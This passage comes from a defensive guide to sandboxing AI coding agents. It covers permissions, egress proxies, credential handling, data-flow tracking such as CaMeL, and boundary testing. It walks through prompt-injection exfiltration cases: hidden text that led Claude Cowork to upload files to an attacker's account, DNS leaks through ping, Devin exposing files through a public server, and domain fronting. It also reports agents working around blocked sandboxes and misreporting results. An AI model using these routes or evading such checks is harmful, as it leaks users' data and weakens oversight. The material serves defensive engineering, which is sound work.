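In the first command, `submit` receives a file name and successfully opens the file with the publisher's rights. In the second, the coder's shell tries to open the file before `submit` starts, and the kernel denies access. `submit` should therefore accept only open files, not names. If the coder's sandbox blocks `sudo`, the coder can send the open file's descriptor over a *Unix domain socket*, a connection between processes on one machine. The publisher still has to check the file's hash against the approved version.

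*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves, for a small programming language, that capabilities don't prevent every confused deputy attack. They stop many attacks in which the attacker names the target, but not attacks in which the attacker's input only influences the deputy's choice. For example, the coder might send the publisher only a version number. If `dev` once approved version 12 and later found a security flaw in it, the coder could ask for version 12 again. The coder passes no file, but the version number determines what the publisher does with the publisher's own key. The publisher should therefore accept only the latest approved version.

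Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities stop all such attacks, but these would make the programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. Tracking which values the attacker has influenced works with fewer restrictions. This is hard to do precisely with a language model, because any text in its input may influence any part of its output.

### Labels and permissions for the whole system

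SEAgent, the flow-tracking system that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, labels each agent as trusted or unverified. It labels each tool by how sensitive its actions are and whether its results are trustworthy. Its policy against confused deputies blocks any tool above low sensitivity if a chain of messages leads to it from an unverified agent, no matter how many trusted agents the chain passes through.

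The researchers tested this policy on one case, in which a user installs a search agent from a stranger and that agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door. Without SEAgent, the trusted agent unlocked the door, but SEAgent blocked the action when it was in use. No large benchmark existed for such attacks, so the test shows that the policy can work but not how often.

The evidence on prompt injection is stronger. On the benchmark AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool, and never against SEAgent. In another test, malicious instructions in a database from which agents retrieve text succeeded 50–80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm. Isolating the tools helped little when IsolateGPT's planning model read the database, and the attacks still succeeded 43–55% of the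 time.

SEAgent's results depend on correct labels. It raised two false alarms, both after an agent read Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled untrustworthy. They suggest labelling it as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would reopen a route for attacks. SEAgent also permits any action that no policy covers, whereas a fail-safe default would deny it. The speed test with several agents ran without policies, so it doesn't show how often policies would interrupt cooperation.

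SEAgent's record of information flows also has no entry for ordinary files, so if the coder writes a file and the publisher later reads it, SEAgent doesn't connect the two actions. An administrator could label the publisher's reading tool as untrustworthy, but the policies might then block every release. SEAgent is better suited to agents that communicate through messages and tools than to the shop's agents, which communicate through directories.

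*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead checks permissions for resources such as calendar days or flights, without tracking where a request came from. It intercepts each call to an online service, works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If any remain, it refuses the call. For example, an agent with permission to read only January can't get events from 1 January to 15 February.

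Its evaluation consists of two demonstrations, one with the history of a simple game and one with a flight booking. In the booking, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. The researchers deliberately triggered the blocked requests and report no success rates against attackers.

AC4A can limit the damage a confused deputy does, but it doesn't prevent the deputy from being confused. Permission to change an event on a certain day also lets the agent delete another event on that day, and the permission lasts until the user removes it. Somebody must also maintain the lists that connect each service's functions to permissions, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation.

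| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an open file | The kernel checks the sender's rights | The request can still influence the recipient's other choices |
| SEAgent's labels | Follow influence through several agents | Need accurate labels and miss transfers through files |
| AC4A's permissions | Cover parts of online services | Apply whoever prompted the request |

For agents that exchange files on one machine, passing open files is the best place to start because it needs no new framework. AC4A's approach is more useful for online services, where the kernel can't distinguish one calendar day from another. Labels are worthwhile when many agents from different sources share powerful tools and one program can observe all their messages.

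### Setting up exchanges between agents

*Each path should have one writer.* If the coder needs to send requests to the publisher, the administrator can create `/srv/shop/mail/coder-to-publisher` with owner `coder`, group `publisher` and mode 2750. Replies go in a second directory that only the publisher can write to. No agent can then overwrite another's messages, and the administrator can trace a harmful message to one account. Only pairs that need to communicate require these extra directories, one for each direction. The coder-to-publisher mailbox adds no new pair to the shop's count, because the coder can already influence the publisher through `src`.

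Recipients should identify a sender by its account rather than by a line such as "From: dev", which anyone who can write the message can add. If only one account can write to a directory, the path identifies the sender. In a shared drop folder, the recipient can check the file's owner, but this is weaker evidence because the owner is normally the account that created the file, and another account may have moved it there. For messages over a Unix domain socket, the kernel can report which account opened the connection. None of these methods can distinguish two agents that share an account.

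*Sub-agents should have fewer rights than their parent.* A sub-agent that reads untrusted text needs its own session, as the coder and the grader do. For example, the coder could have a helper that reads bug reports but can't write to `src` or run the tests. If an instruction in a report misleads the helper, it can return a bad summary but can't change the program directly. Sub-agents' credentials should be narrower too. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own limited token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's token.

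*Agents that should be separate should not share a store they can both write to.* They can use it to exchange messages even if nobody intended that. Temporary directories, package caches, databases and shared logs are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the machine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated in July 2026 through a shared service that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Each agent should have its own temporary directory and cache. If the agents all need the same software packages, a separate account can fill one cache that they can only read.

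## Network access, keys and local services

File permissions control which files a component can open, but not what it does with their contents. The shop's coder has to read customers' messages in `inbox`, and if it can also connect to the internet, it can send those messages to anyone. Keys cause a similar problem, because a key works wherever a service accepts it, whatever the permissions on the developer's machine. If an agent can send commands to a local service with more rights, the agent can use it to do things that the kernel would not let the agent do itself.

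### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose the coder's sandbox restricts file access but leaves the network open. The coder can't read the deployment key, but it can send out any file it is allowed to read, including customers' addresses and unpublished code. Narrower file permissions can't fix this, because the coder needs those files for its job.

Claude Code has a setting that turns off its sandbox's file restrictions and leaves only the network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command could then change a shell start-up file or a program that the user often runs. The user would later run the changed file outside the sandbox, where the list of permitted sites doesn't apply. In the shop, `coder` can't change `dev`'s start-up files, but it could change its own, and its next session might load them before the sandbox starts.

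The developer can therefore extend the access matrix to network destinations and keys. If the reader, coder, grader and publisher are all agents, each of their harnesses has to contact the company that runs the model. The `runner` account only runs code for the tests, so it needs no connection:

| Component | Must connect to | Keys it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Mail server, model provider | Mailbox password, model key |
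| Coder | Model provider | Model key |
| Grader | Model provider | Model key |
| Runner | Nothing | None |
| Publisher | Web server, model provider | Deployment key, model key |

Wang and Zheng warn against combining private data, untrusted text and outside communication in one context. They suggest splitting such a task into a stage that reads the untrusted text without network access and a stage that has network access but never sees that text. The shop's reader combines all three. If an ordinary script fetches the mail, the reader no longer needs access to the mail server or its password, and its only remaining connection is to the model provider.

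### Controlling outgoing traffic

Security engineers call traffic that leaves a sandbox *egress*. The usual way to control it is to remove the sandbox's network connection and leave one way out through a *proxy*. This program runs outside the sandbox, compares each destination with a list of approved ones (an *allowlist*), and forwards or refuses the request. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* does this for a Docker container with two options, among others:

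```
docker run --network none \
  -v /var/run/proxy.sock:/var/run/proxy.sock:ro \
  agent-image
```

The first option removes the connection, and the second makes the proxy's Unix domain socket available inside the container. Environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` direct programs to the proxy. Some programs ignore these variables, but their connections fail because they have no other route.

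Checking commands in the harness is weaker than restricting the network itself. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code ran `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without asking for permission. An instruction hidden in a source file could make the agent read a key and then ping a host name that contained it. To find the host's address, the computer would look up the name through the domain name system (DNS), which would send the key to the attacker's server even if no computer answered the ping. In a container without a network, the lookup fails. Claude Code's current proxy looks up a name only after approving it.

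Data can also leave through an incoming connection. The coding agent Devin had a tool that made a local web server available on the internet. A malicious web page got Devin to start a server that displayed all its files, publish it with this tool and send the address to the attacker. A tool that allows incoming connections needs its own limits, which the agent can't change.

By default, Claude Code's proxy checks only the host name a program supplies, because the rest of the request is encrypted. This allows *domain fronting*, in which a program names an approved site in the visible part of the connection and an attacker's site, served by the same hosting company, in the encrypted part. To prevent this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the administrator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept it. Decrypting the traffic also allows more precise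 rules. Sandlock, for example, can restrict requests by method and path as well as by host.

### How files left Claude Cowork through an approved address

The virtual machine in Claude Cowork could connect only to approved sites. One of them was `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork needs in order to work. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, demonstrated an attack through this address:

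1. The user connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that claims to explain how to analyse them. The document also contains instructions in white, 1-point text.
2. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the help of the document.
3. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads the largest file to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's API key.
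4. The proxy lets the request through because the address is on the allowlist, and the file appears in the attacker's account.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also extracted customer records with Opus 4.5, a more resistant model, in a different scenario.

The allowlist checked where a request was going but not whose account it used. A file uploaded to `api.anthropic.com` goes to the account whose API key is in the request. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had described the same way of getting files out of Claude's chat product in October 2025 and suggested limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed that report as out of scope within an hour, then reversed the decision five days later. According to PromptArmor, the flaw was still open when Cowork launched.

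Anthropic fixed it with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and forwards only those that carry the token Cowork issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code that gained administrator rights inside the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

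Anthropic concluded that approving an address on an allowlist grants access to every function available there, including functions the developer doesn't know about. Broad entries are therefore risky. Docker warns that its sandboxes allow `*.googleapis.com` by default, which covers many services besides Google's AI models. Allowing `github.com` is useful for downloading libraries, but an attacker with an account there can supply a key for uploading to that account.

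Before approving an address, the developer should check whether a stranger could receive data through it. If so, a decrypting proxy can require the developer's own account or permit only certain operations. For example, Git puts `git-upload-pack` in the address when it downloads and `git-receive-pack` when it uploads, so a proxy can allow downloads and refuse uploads. The coder can get libraries from the shared read-only cache, so it needs no outside site for them.

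### Keeping keys out of reach

An agent that can read a key can copy it into a commit message or a web request, and anyone who finds it can use it until someone revokes it. Keys are often stored in project files such as `.env` and `.npmrc`, in home-directory files such as `~/.git-credentials`, and in environment variables. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a prompt injection that made Devin leak secrets from its environment variables. Claude Code can hide such variables from sandboxed commands, but the developer has to name each one, as with files.

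It is safer to keep the key outside the sandbox and let a proxy add it to approved requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a system in which the key stays in the host's keychain and the sandbox contains only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, the proxy checks that the destination may receive the key, inserts it and forwards the request. The agent can do its work without the model or any command it runs seeing the key.

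Keys can still leak despite this protection. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker stores the keys in an ordinary file, and any process that can read the file can take them. In Claude Code, unless the developer lists the hosts that should receive a particular key, the proxy sends the real key to any approved site when a request to that site contains the placeholder. A service may also repeat the key in an error message. Docker removes user-defined keys from responses, but it can miss a key that the service has split across several fields.

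SSH keys need a different method because they are used to sign login requests and are not sent to the server. The helper program `ssh-agent` keeps the key on the host and signs the requests, and Docker can forward a connection to it into the sandbox. Processes in the sandbox can't copy the key, but they can use it to log in to any server that accepts it and that the network rules let them reach.

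Short-lived tokens with narrow rights limit the damage further. In Claude Code's web version, Git receives a special token that works only with Anthropic's proxy. Anthropic says the proxy checks this token, the repository and the branch before attaching the user's real GitHub token. An agent that leaks the special token therefore does not expose the user's GitHub account.

The shop's publisher can read the deployment key in `release`, so a prompt injection could make it publish the key. The administrator can instead give the key to a small ordinary program that runs under a new account, `deployer`. The publisher passes this program an open copy of the code over a Unix domain socket. The program checks the copy's hash against the grader's verdict and `dev`'s approval, then sends the code to the web server.

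A proxy protects the key but not everything the key gives access to. If the proxy adds a GitHub token with full rights, the agent can still delete branches or post private code in a public discussion. With a model key, it can run up a large bill. The agent can't use the key from another machine or after the session ends, and the proxy can log every request. But preventing misuse during the session requires a token with fewer rights, or a proxy that checks the operation as well as the address.

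### Privileged local services

Docker's background service usually runs as root and accepts commands through a Unix domain socket. An agent that can connect to this socket can start a container with the host's whole disk mounted inside, then read or change any file on it. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing access to the socket effectively gives the agent access to the host, and Pillar found that agents in three products could reach it. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because this protects only the socket file, not the service behind it. On most Linux systems, members of the `docker` group can use the socket, so `coder` must not be in that group.

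On Linux, Claude Code can block Unix domain sockets only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter. Since Docker commands don't work in its sandbox, users may add `docker compose` to the commands that run outside it. This command reads its instructions from a project file, so an agent that can write that file and run the command can start almost anything with the user's rights. An agent that needs containers should have its own Docker service inside a virtual machine, as in Docker's sandboxes, with no connection to the host's Docker service.

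Other services listen on network ports, such as a development database that may accept any connection from the same machine without a password. On many rented cloud servers, programs can request temporary credentials for the cloud account from the address `169.254.169.254`. Claude Code's proxy refuses an approved host name, other than `localhost`, if it resolves only to local addresses such as this one. The check doesn't apply if somebody has approved the numeric address itself.

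On Linux, this command lists the TCP ports and Unix domain sockets on which services are listening:

```
ss -lntx
```

For each service the agent can reach, the developer should find out which account it runs under and what it does on request. The developer should do the same for local MCP servers, even those missing from the list, because some communicate with the harness directly and run with the user's full rights.

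### Harmful content in a permitted place

An agent has to write somewhere to be useful. The kernel can check whether `coder` may write to `src/cart.py`, but not whether a new line fixes a bug or gives one customer every product for free, because both changes involve the same account, file and operation. Similarly, a proxy can confirm that a reply is going to the right customer even if the text contains another customer's address.

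No access rule can remove this risk, because access rules control who may do what to which object, and the harm here comes from the content being written. Forbidding the write would also stop the work. Code review and tests catch only some of the harmful changes.

### Tracking where data came from

A stricter approach follows untrusted data through a task and restricts its use. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this with two language models. Suppose `dev` asks an agent to summarise today's complaints and email the summary to a colleague, Ana. A planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program:

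```
messages = read_inbox()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the complaints", messages)
send_email("ana@shop.example", summary)
```

The quarantined model reads the messages but can't use any tools. An instruction hidden in a complaint can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient, because the planning model has already written those steps without seeing the complaint. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against the security policy, so it could block the email if Ana isn't allowed to see some of the data in the summary.

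Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent gives work to several others. Averaged over five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark set, so a determined attacker might do better. The researchers also switched off the label policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

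The attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, the main agent put a summary of database records into its request to a notification agent. The summary contained a planted instruction. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the intended colleague. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, stopped all the attacks by passing instructions and untrusted data separately. The shop's mailboxes would need the same separation.

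Agents complete less work with this protection. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planning model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, and stronger models do this better.

Small models have much more trouble. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights, 13 of them small enough for modest hardware:

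| Protection | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tasks completed when not attacked | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

An agent's cost depends largely on how many tokens (pieces of text) its model processes. CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, partly because the models often had to repair programs that didn't run. With the larger model GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a similar increase, to 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for a typical task.

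CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, requires less of the model. The model lists all actions that change something before reading any untrusted text. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other object it affects. This stopped every attack at the lowest cost, but the agents still completed less than half as many tasks as unprotected ones. The list can't contain loops or decisions that depend on what the agent later finds.

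Both systems suit tasks whose steps are clear in advance, such as sorting messages or sending a report. They suit the shop's coder poorly, because it must read a complaint and some code before deciding what to change. They also don't check whether free text is true or harmless. An attacker who can't redirect an email meant for Ana may still be able to put a false complaint in it.

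## Testing the boundary and keeping it usable

The shop's boundary now depends on accounts, directory modes, mounts, settings files, a proxy and several start-up scripts. A mistake in any of them may go unnoticed, because an agent with too much access still works normally. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into testable rules and checks them on Joshi's own harness. Eleven held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. One of the rules that failed was that login keys stay hidden from every tool in every mode. Joshi found these gaps in a harness he or she had built, so a developer who has only read a harness's documentation should expect some too.

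### Trying every forbidden access

The access matrix doubles as a list of tests. Four components, five directories and two operations (reading and writing) make 40 combinations, of which the matrix permits 14 and forbids 26. The administrator puts a harmless file named `probe.txt` in each directory, with the same owner, group and mode as the files around it, and runs this script as each component:

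```
for d in inbox src tests verdicts release; do
  f=/srv/shop/$d/probe.txt
  cat "$f" > /dev/null && echo "can read $d"
  true >> "$f" && echo "can change files in $d"
  mktemp -p "/srv/shop/$d" && echo "can create files in $d"
done
```

The fourth line opens the file for writing but adds nothing to it. For the coder, the script should report that it can read `inbox`, `src` and `tests`, and can change and create files in `src`. Every other attempt should end in an error. "Permission denied" shows that the attempt reached the file permissions. "No such file or directory" may mean that the sandbox hides the directory, or only that somebody misspelt the path, so the administrator should check that the same path works outside the sandbox.

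The start-up script that launches the component's harness should also launch the test script, so that the test runs with the same account, groups and sandbox. Running it with a plain `sudo -u coder` would test only the account. The test is best run on a copy of the machine, because it may damage real files if it gets through the boundary.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) run three kinds of probe before letting an agent into a sandbox. Direct probes attempt the forbidden operation. Adversarial probes try to bypass the restriction, for example through a nested shell or a numeric network address. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the sandbox.

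The script above covers the direct and enablement probes for files. Joshi's list is a good start for the adversarial probes: renaming the forbidden path, renaming its parent, moving another file into its place, creating it if it doesn't exist yet, and trying to reach it through a symbolic link, a hard link and a socket.

The same attempts have to go through every tool, because different checks cover different tools. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, lists fifteen ways for a coding agent to read a protected file. The agent worked on a program that simulates fluid flow, and some source files contained unpublished models that the compiler had to read and the agent must not. Neither the harness's permission rules nor its sandbox covered all fifteen:

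| Way to read the file | Routes | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command, such as `cat` | 2 | Refuse | Refuses |
| Disguised command, such as a Python script or a symbolic link | 7 | Miss it | Refuses |
| The harness's own file tool | 1 | Refuse | Doesn't apply |
| Permitted program that prints the file: compiler, build recipe, `git show` | 3 | Miss it | Misses it |
| MCP server or hook | 2 | Miss it | Doesn't apply |

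Roy ran only two of these, both ordinary commands, and worked out the rest from the rules and the documentation, so the table is more useful as a list of things to try than as a set of results. The Git route is easy to forget, and the matrix has no column for `.git`. If `dev` keeps the shop's repository in `/srv/shop/.git` and other accounts can read it, the reader and the publisher can get the tests from its history, even though they can't access `tests` itself. Giving the `.git` folder mode 0700 prevents this.

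### Judging the result by the files

A tester also has to confirm that each attempt took place. Li and colleagues describe several false results from their own experiments. In one test, they searched for web content that an agent might have left behind after a task. Two agents had used a fetch tool that rejected the address, so the test passed only because no content had arrived. In another, their first forged transcript record failed only because its format was wrong. To catch such errors, the tester can switch the protection off on the copy and check that the same attempt then succeeds.

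An agent may report a success or a failure that never happened, so the files have to decide. Before the test, the administrator can record their state by running these commands as root in a directory that no agent can reach:

```
find /srv /home /tmp -printf '%p %y %u %g %m %l\n' | sort > before.txt
find /srv /home /tmp -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort > before.sums
```

The first command lists every path with its type, owner, group, mode and link target, and the second records a hash of each file's contents. Running both again afterwards and comparing the lists with `diff` shows every lasting change in those directories.

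The record should cover more than the files the task was about. In one task from *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a collection of safety tests for coding agents, a supplied program for renaming data files also writes junk files to a fixed location. One agent tried the program on copies in a temporary directory and inspected only those copies. Ten junk files appeared in the real workspace, and the check on the renamed files still passed. In another run, the agent first gave the program a different root directory, so the junk files landed inside the test area, and the agent rejected the program.

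### Marker files

Reading a file doesn't change its contents, so comparing hashes can't reveal it. A *marker file* can. It looks valuable, contains a unique string, and sits where no component has any reason to open it, such as `/srv/shop/release/old-key`. On Linux, the audit system can log every time a process opens the file for reading:

```
auditctl -w /srv/shop/release/old-key -p r -k marker
ausearch -k marker
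```

The first command adds the rule, and the second lists the log entries with the account and program responsible. Backup programs and virus scanners will also appear in the log, so `dev` needs to know which entries to expect. A marker in `release` is useful because the publisher has permission to read it but doesn't need to for its normal job, so if it ever does, something else has directed it there.

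Searching transcripts and network logs for the unique string is easier but less reliable. Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret from the environment variables of another process running under the same account. Codex CLI's agent printed the secret in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret before printing it in every run, so a search for the string would have missed those reads.

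A marker can also show which layer stopped an attempt. An exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts one in a project's `.env` file, adds a rule against reading that file and leaves the sandbox off. The rule stops Claude Code's file tool from reading the marker, but a script that opens the file still prints it. With the sandbox on, the same script fails, because Claude Code adds any path it has a rule against reading to the sandbox's list of blocked paths.

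### Missing parts and updates

Some harnesses run commands unprotected when their sandbox can't start, so the tests should include that failure. On the copy, the administrator can remove bubblewrap, stop the proxy and rename the settings file, one at a time. After each change, the administrator can restart the harness and attempt a forbidden write and a forbidden connection. The restart matters because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code checks for the sandbox's required packages only at start-up.

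Li and colleagues ran a similar test on the models that approve actions in Claude Code and Codex CLI. They replaced the models' replies with malformed text, empty text, an error, a dropped connection or no reply. Both harnesses blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. A tester who stopped after 30 seconds would have seen no change to the files and could not have known whether the action had been blocked or was still pending.

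An update to the harness, the kernel or an editor can change what a boundary covers, as can a new group or mount. People easily forget to repeat the tests after such changes. They can avoid this by running the quick probes whenever a component starts and refusing to start the agent if any probe fails.

### How many runs are enough

A scripted attempt to get past a fixed rule needs only one or two runs, because the kernel returns the same result for the same attempt under the same conditions. But to find errors that depend on timing, the tester has to repeat the attempt many times while another process swaps the files.

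A model may act differently each time, so a test of its behaviour needs many more runs. By the same formula as for repeated attacks, an agent that breaks a rule with probability *p* in each independent run has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of *n* clean runs in a row. The upper bound at one-sided 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean series would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

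For five clean runs, this gives 45%. An agent that broke the rule in almost half of its sessions would still pass a five-run test one time in 20. The bound falls slowly:

| Clean runs | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no run fails, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, for more than about 20 runs. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs 473 runs for a bound of 1%.

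The bound applies only to the situations the tester tried. Three hundred runs of one ordinary request are weak evidence of how the model will handle a request written by an attacker, and a new version of the model needs a new series of runs. Checking whether the kernel allows an operation takes a second, and the result doesn't depend on how the request is worded. This is a practical reason to enforce a rule through permissions wherever they can express it.

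### What strict policies cost

A boundary can pass every test and still get in the way. Davidovich and colleagues measured the cost with 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each task under each policy. Seven tasks required something that the strictest policy forbids. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Outcome | Root, no restrictions | Ordinary account | Ordinary account, mostly read-only disk, approved sites only |
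|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. The disk and network restrictions lowered the success rate by only another 1.8 percentage points on average, a small loss for much better containment. Results varied widely between models, though. Over all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points. Grok 4.5's fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%.

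The agents rarely stopped when the policy blocked them. In two tasks studied closely with one model, the typical cost of a run tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling its tools from source. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. Listing the permitted directories and sites in the standing instructions, and asking the agent to report when it is blocked, should save some of this effort.

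An administrator can also predict which tasks a strict policy will affect. Success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strictest policy, and barely changed on the 50 where it still worked. Running the project's own build and tests inside the boundary before any agent starts will therefore reveal most of the problems.

Command filters can also block legitimate work and need frequent revision. Roy's harness refused 64 commands in seven weeks of ordinary research. In 54 of those cases, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the harness refused the whole line because just one of them mentioned a protected file. Roy's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision still had to close gaps for 15 commands, which the list had blocked for a protected directory but not for a single protected file.

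Roy's case is also hard to handle with separate accounts. A build account could read the protected files and return only the compiler's messages, but those messages quote the lines that contain errors. Removing the quoted lines would make it hard for the agent to correct its mistakes, while leaving them in would expose some protected text.

### Activity that security software can't see

Many companies install software that watches the processes on employees' computers for signs of an attack. A virtual machine such as Claude Cowork's hides its processes from that software, and Anthropic acknowledges that logs exported afterwards don't replace live monitoring.

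Sandboxes that share the host's kernel, such as bubblewrap and ordinary containers, usually leave their processes visible to security software on the host. With a virtual machine, a company can install monitoring inside it, or log changes to the mounted folders and requests through the proxy from outside. The security team needs to agree to the choice between stronger isolation and better visibility before the agents are deployed.

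### How exceptions wear a boundary away

People are tempted to make an exception each time a sandbox blocks a task. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and GPU access, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

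People who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to agree. Of the 16 participants in a study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. Past approvals are therefore an unreliable guide for a harness to learn from, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), cutting the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered.

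A narrower change often solves the problem. Anthropic recommends giving sandboxed commands write access to the one directory a tool needs, instead of running the whole tool outside the sandbox. The JavaScript test runner Jest can hang in Claude Code's sandbox because its helper Watchman doesn't work there, and running `jest --no-watchman` avoids this without any exception to the sandbox. If a command has to run outside, Joshi says a lasting permission should match that command byte for byte, and the harness should store the permission where no agent can write.

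These signs suggest that exceptions are weakening a boundary:

| Sign | Likely cause | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More and more commands run outside the sandbox | Tools lack a path or a site | Permit that path or site |
| A stored permission covers a whole program, such as `Bash(python3 *)` | Somebody chose "Always allow" | Permit the exact command |
| `coder` belongs to a group the matrix doesn't give it | A quick repair of an access error | Correct the file's group or mode |
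| Developers use bypass mode for daily work | Too many prompts | Put the whole harness in a stronger sandbox |
| Blocked attempts suddenly drop to zero | The sandbox may not be running | Run the probes |
| Nobody remembers why an exception exists | A temporary fix became permanent | Remove it and see what fails |

To make the last of these less common, `dev` can record a reason, an owner and an end date for each exception.

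### YoloFS

Fixed policies are hard to get right because somebody has to predict what a task will need. YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, postpones many of those decisions. When an agent's command changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the result separately and leaves the original on disk unchanged. The agent's later commands use the new version. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't do this itself.

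YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned changes stay in the record for the user to inspect.

Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS controls access as well. For each path, the user can allow access, deny it, allow only reading, or require a prompt before writing or before any access. A path without its own rule inherits the rule of the nearest directory above it. When a prompt is required, the kernel pauses the program while the user decides, and denies access if no answer comes in time. For example, if a downloaded library tries to read the user's SSH key during a build, YoloFS asks about the key file, whereas an ordinary prompt would show only the harmless-looking command `cargo build`.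 The user can save the answer as a rule and change it later without restarting the agent.

To test the snapshots, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 routine jobs whose commands secretly damaged files, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11. In the other 3, it treated the damage as part of the job, for example when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted it. Those changes were still waiting for the user's review, so the originals were safe. Without YoloFS, the same model caused the damage in 10 of the 11 jobs and stopped to ask the user in one.

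The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as copying or searching:

| Configuration | Success | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success. Codex CLI did equally well, though with a different model. A test program answered every question with "allow", so the figures don't show whether people would answer YoloFS's questions more wisely. In a session of work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except that accepting more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

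YoloFS can't undo a sent email or a change to a remote database, so it doesn't replace network limits. It runs only on Linux. The 11 test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, which made damage easy to spot. If thousands of files changed, people could approve the changes without reading them, as they do with other prompts. For the routine tasks, the researchers told the agents to use shell commands, so anyone who adopts YoloFS should also test the harness's own file tools. In the shop, the grader would not see the coder's changes until `dev` accepted them, so YoloFS suits a developer working with one agent better than a pipeline that has to run overnight.

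### Acceptance checklist

A boundary is ready for use when none of these observations occurs:

| Requirement | Observation that fails it |
|---|---|
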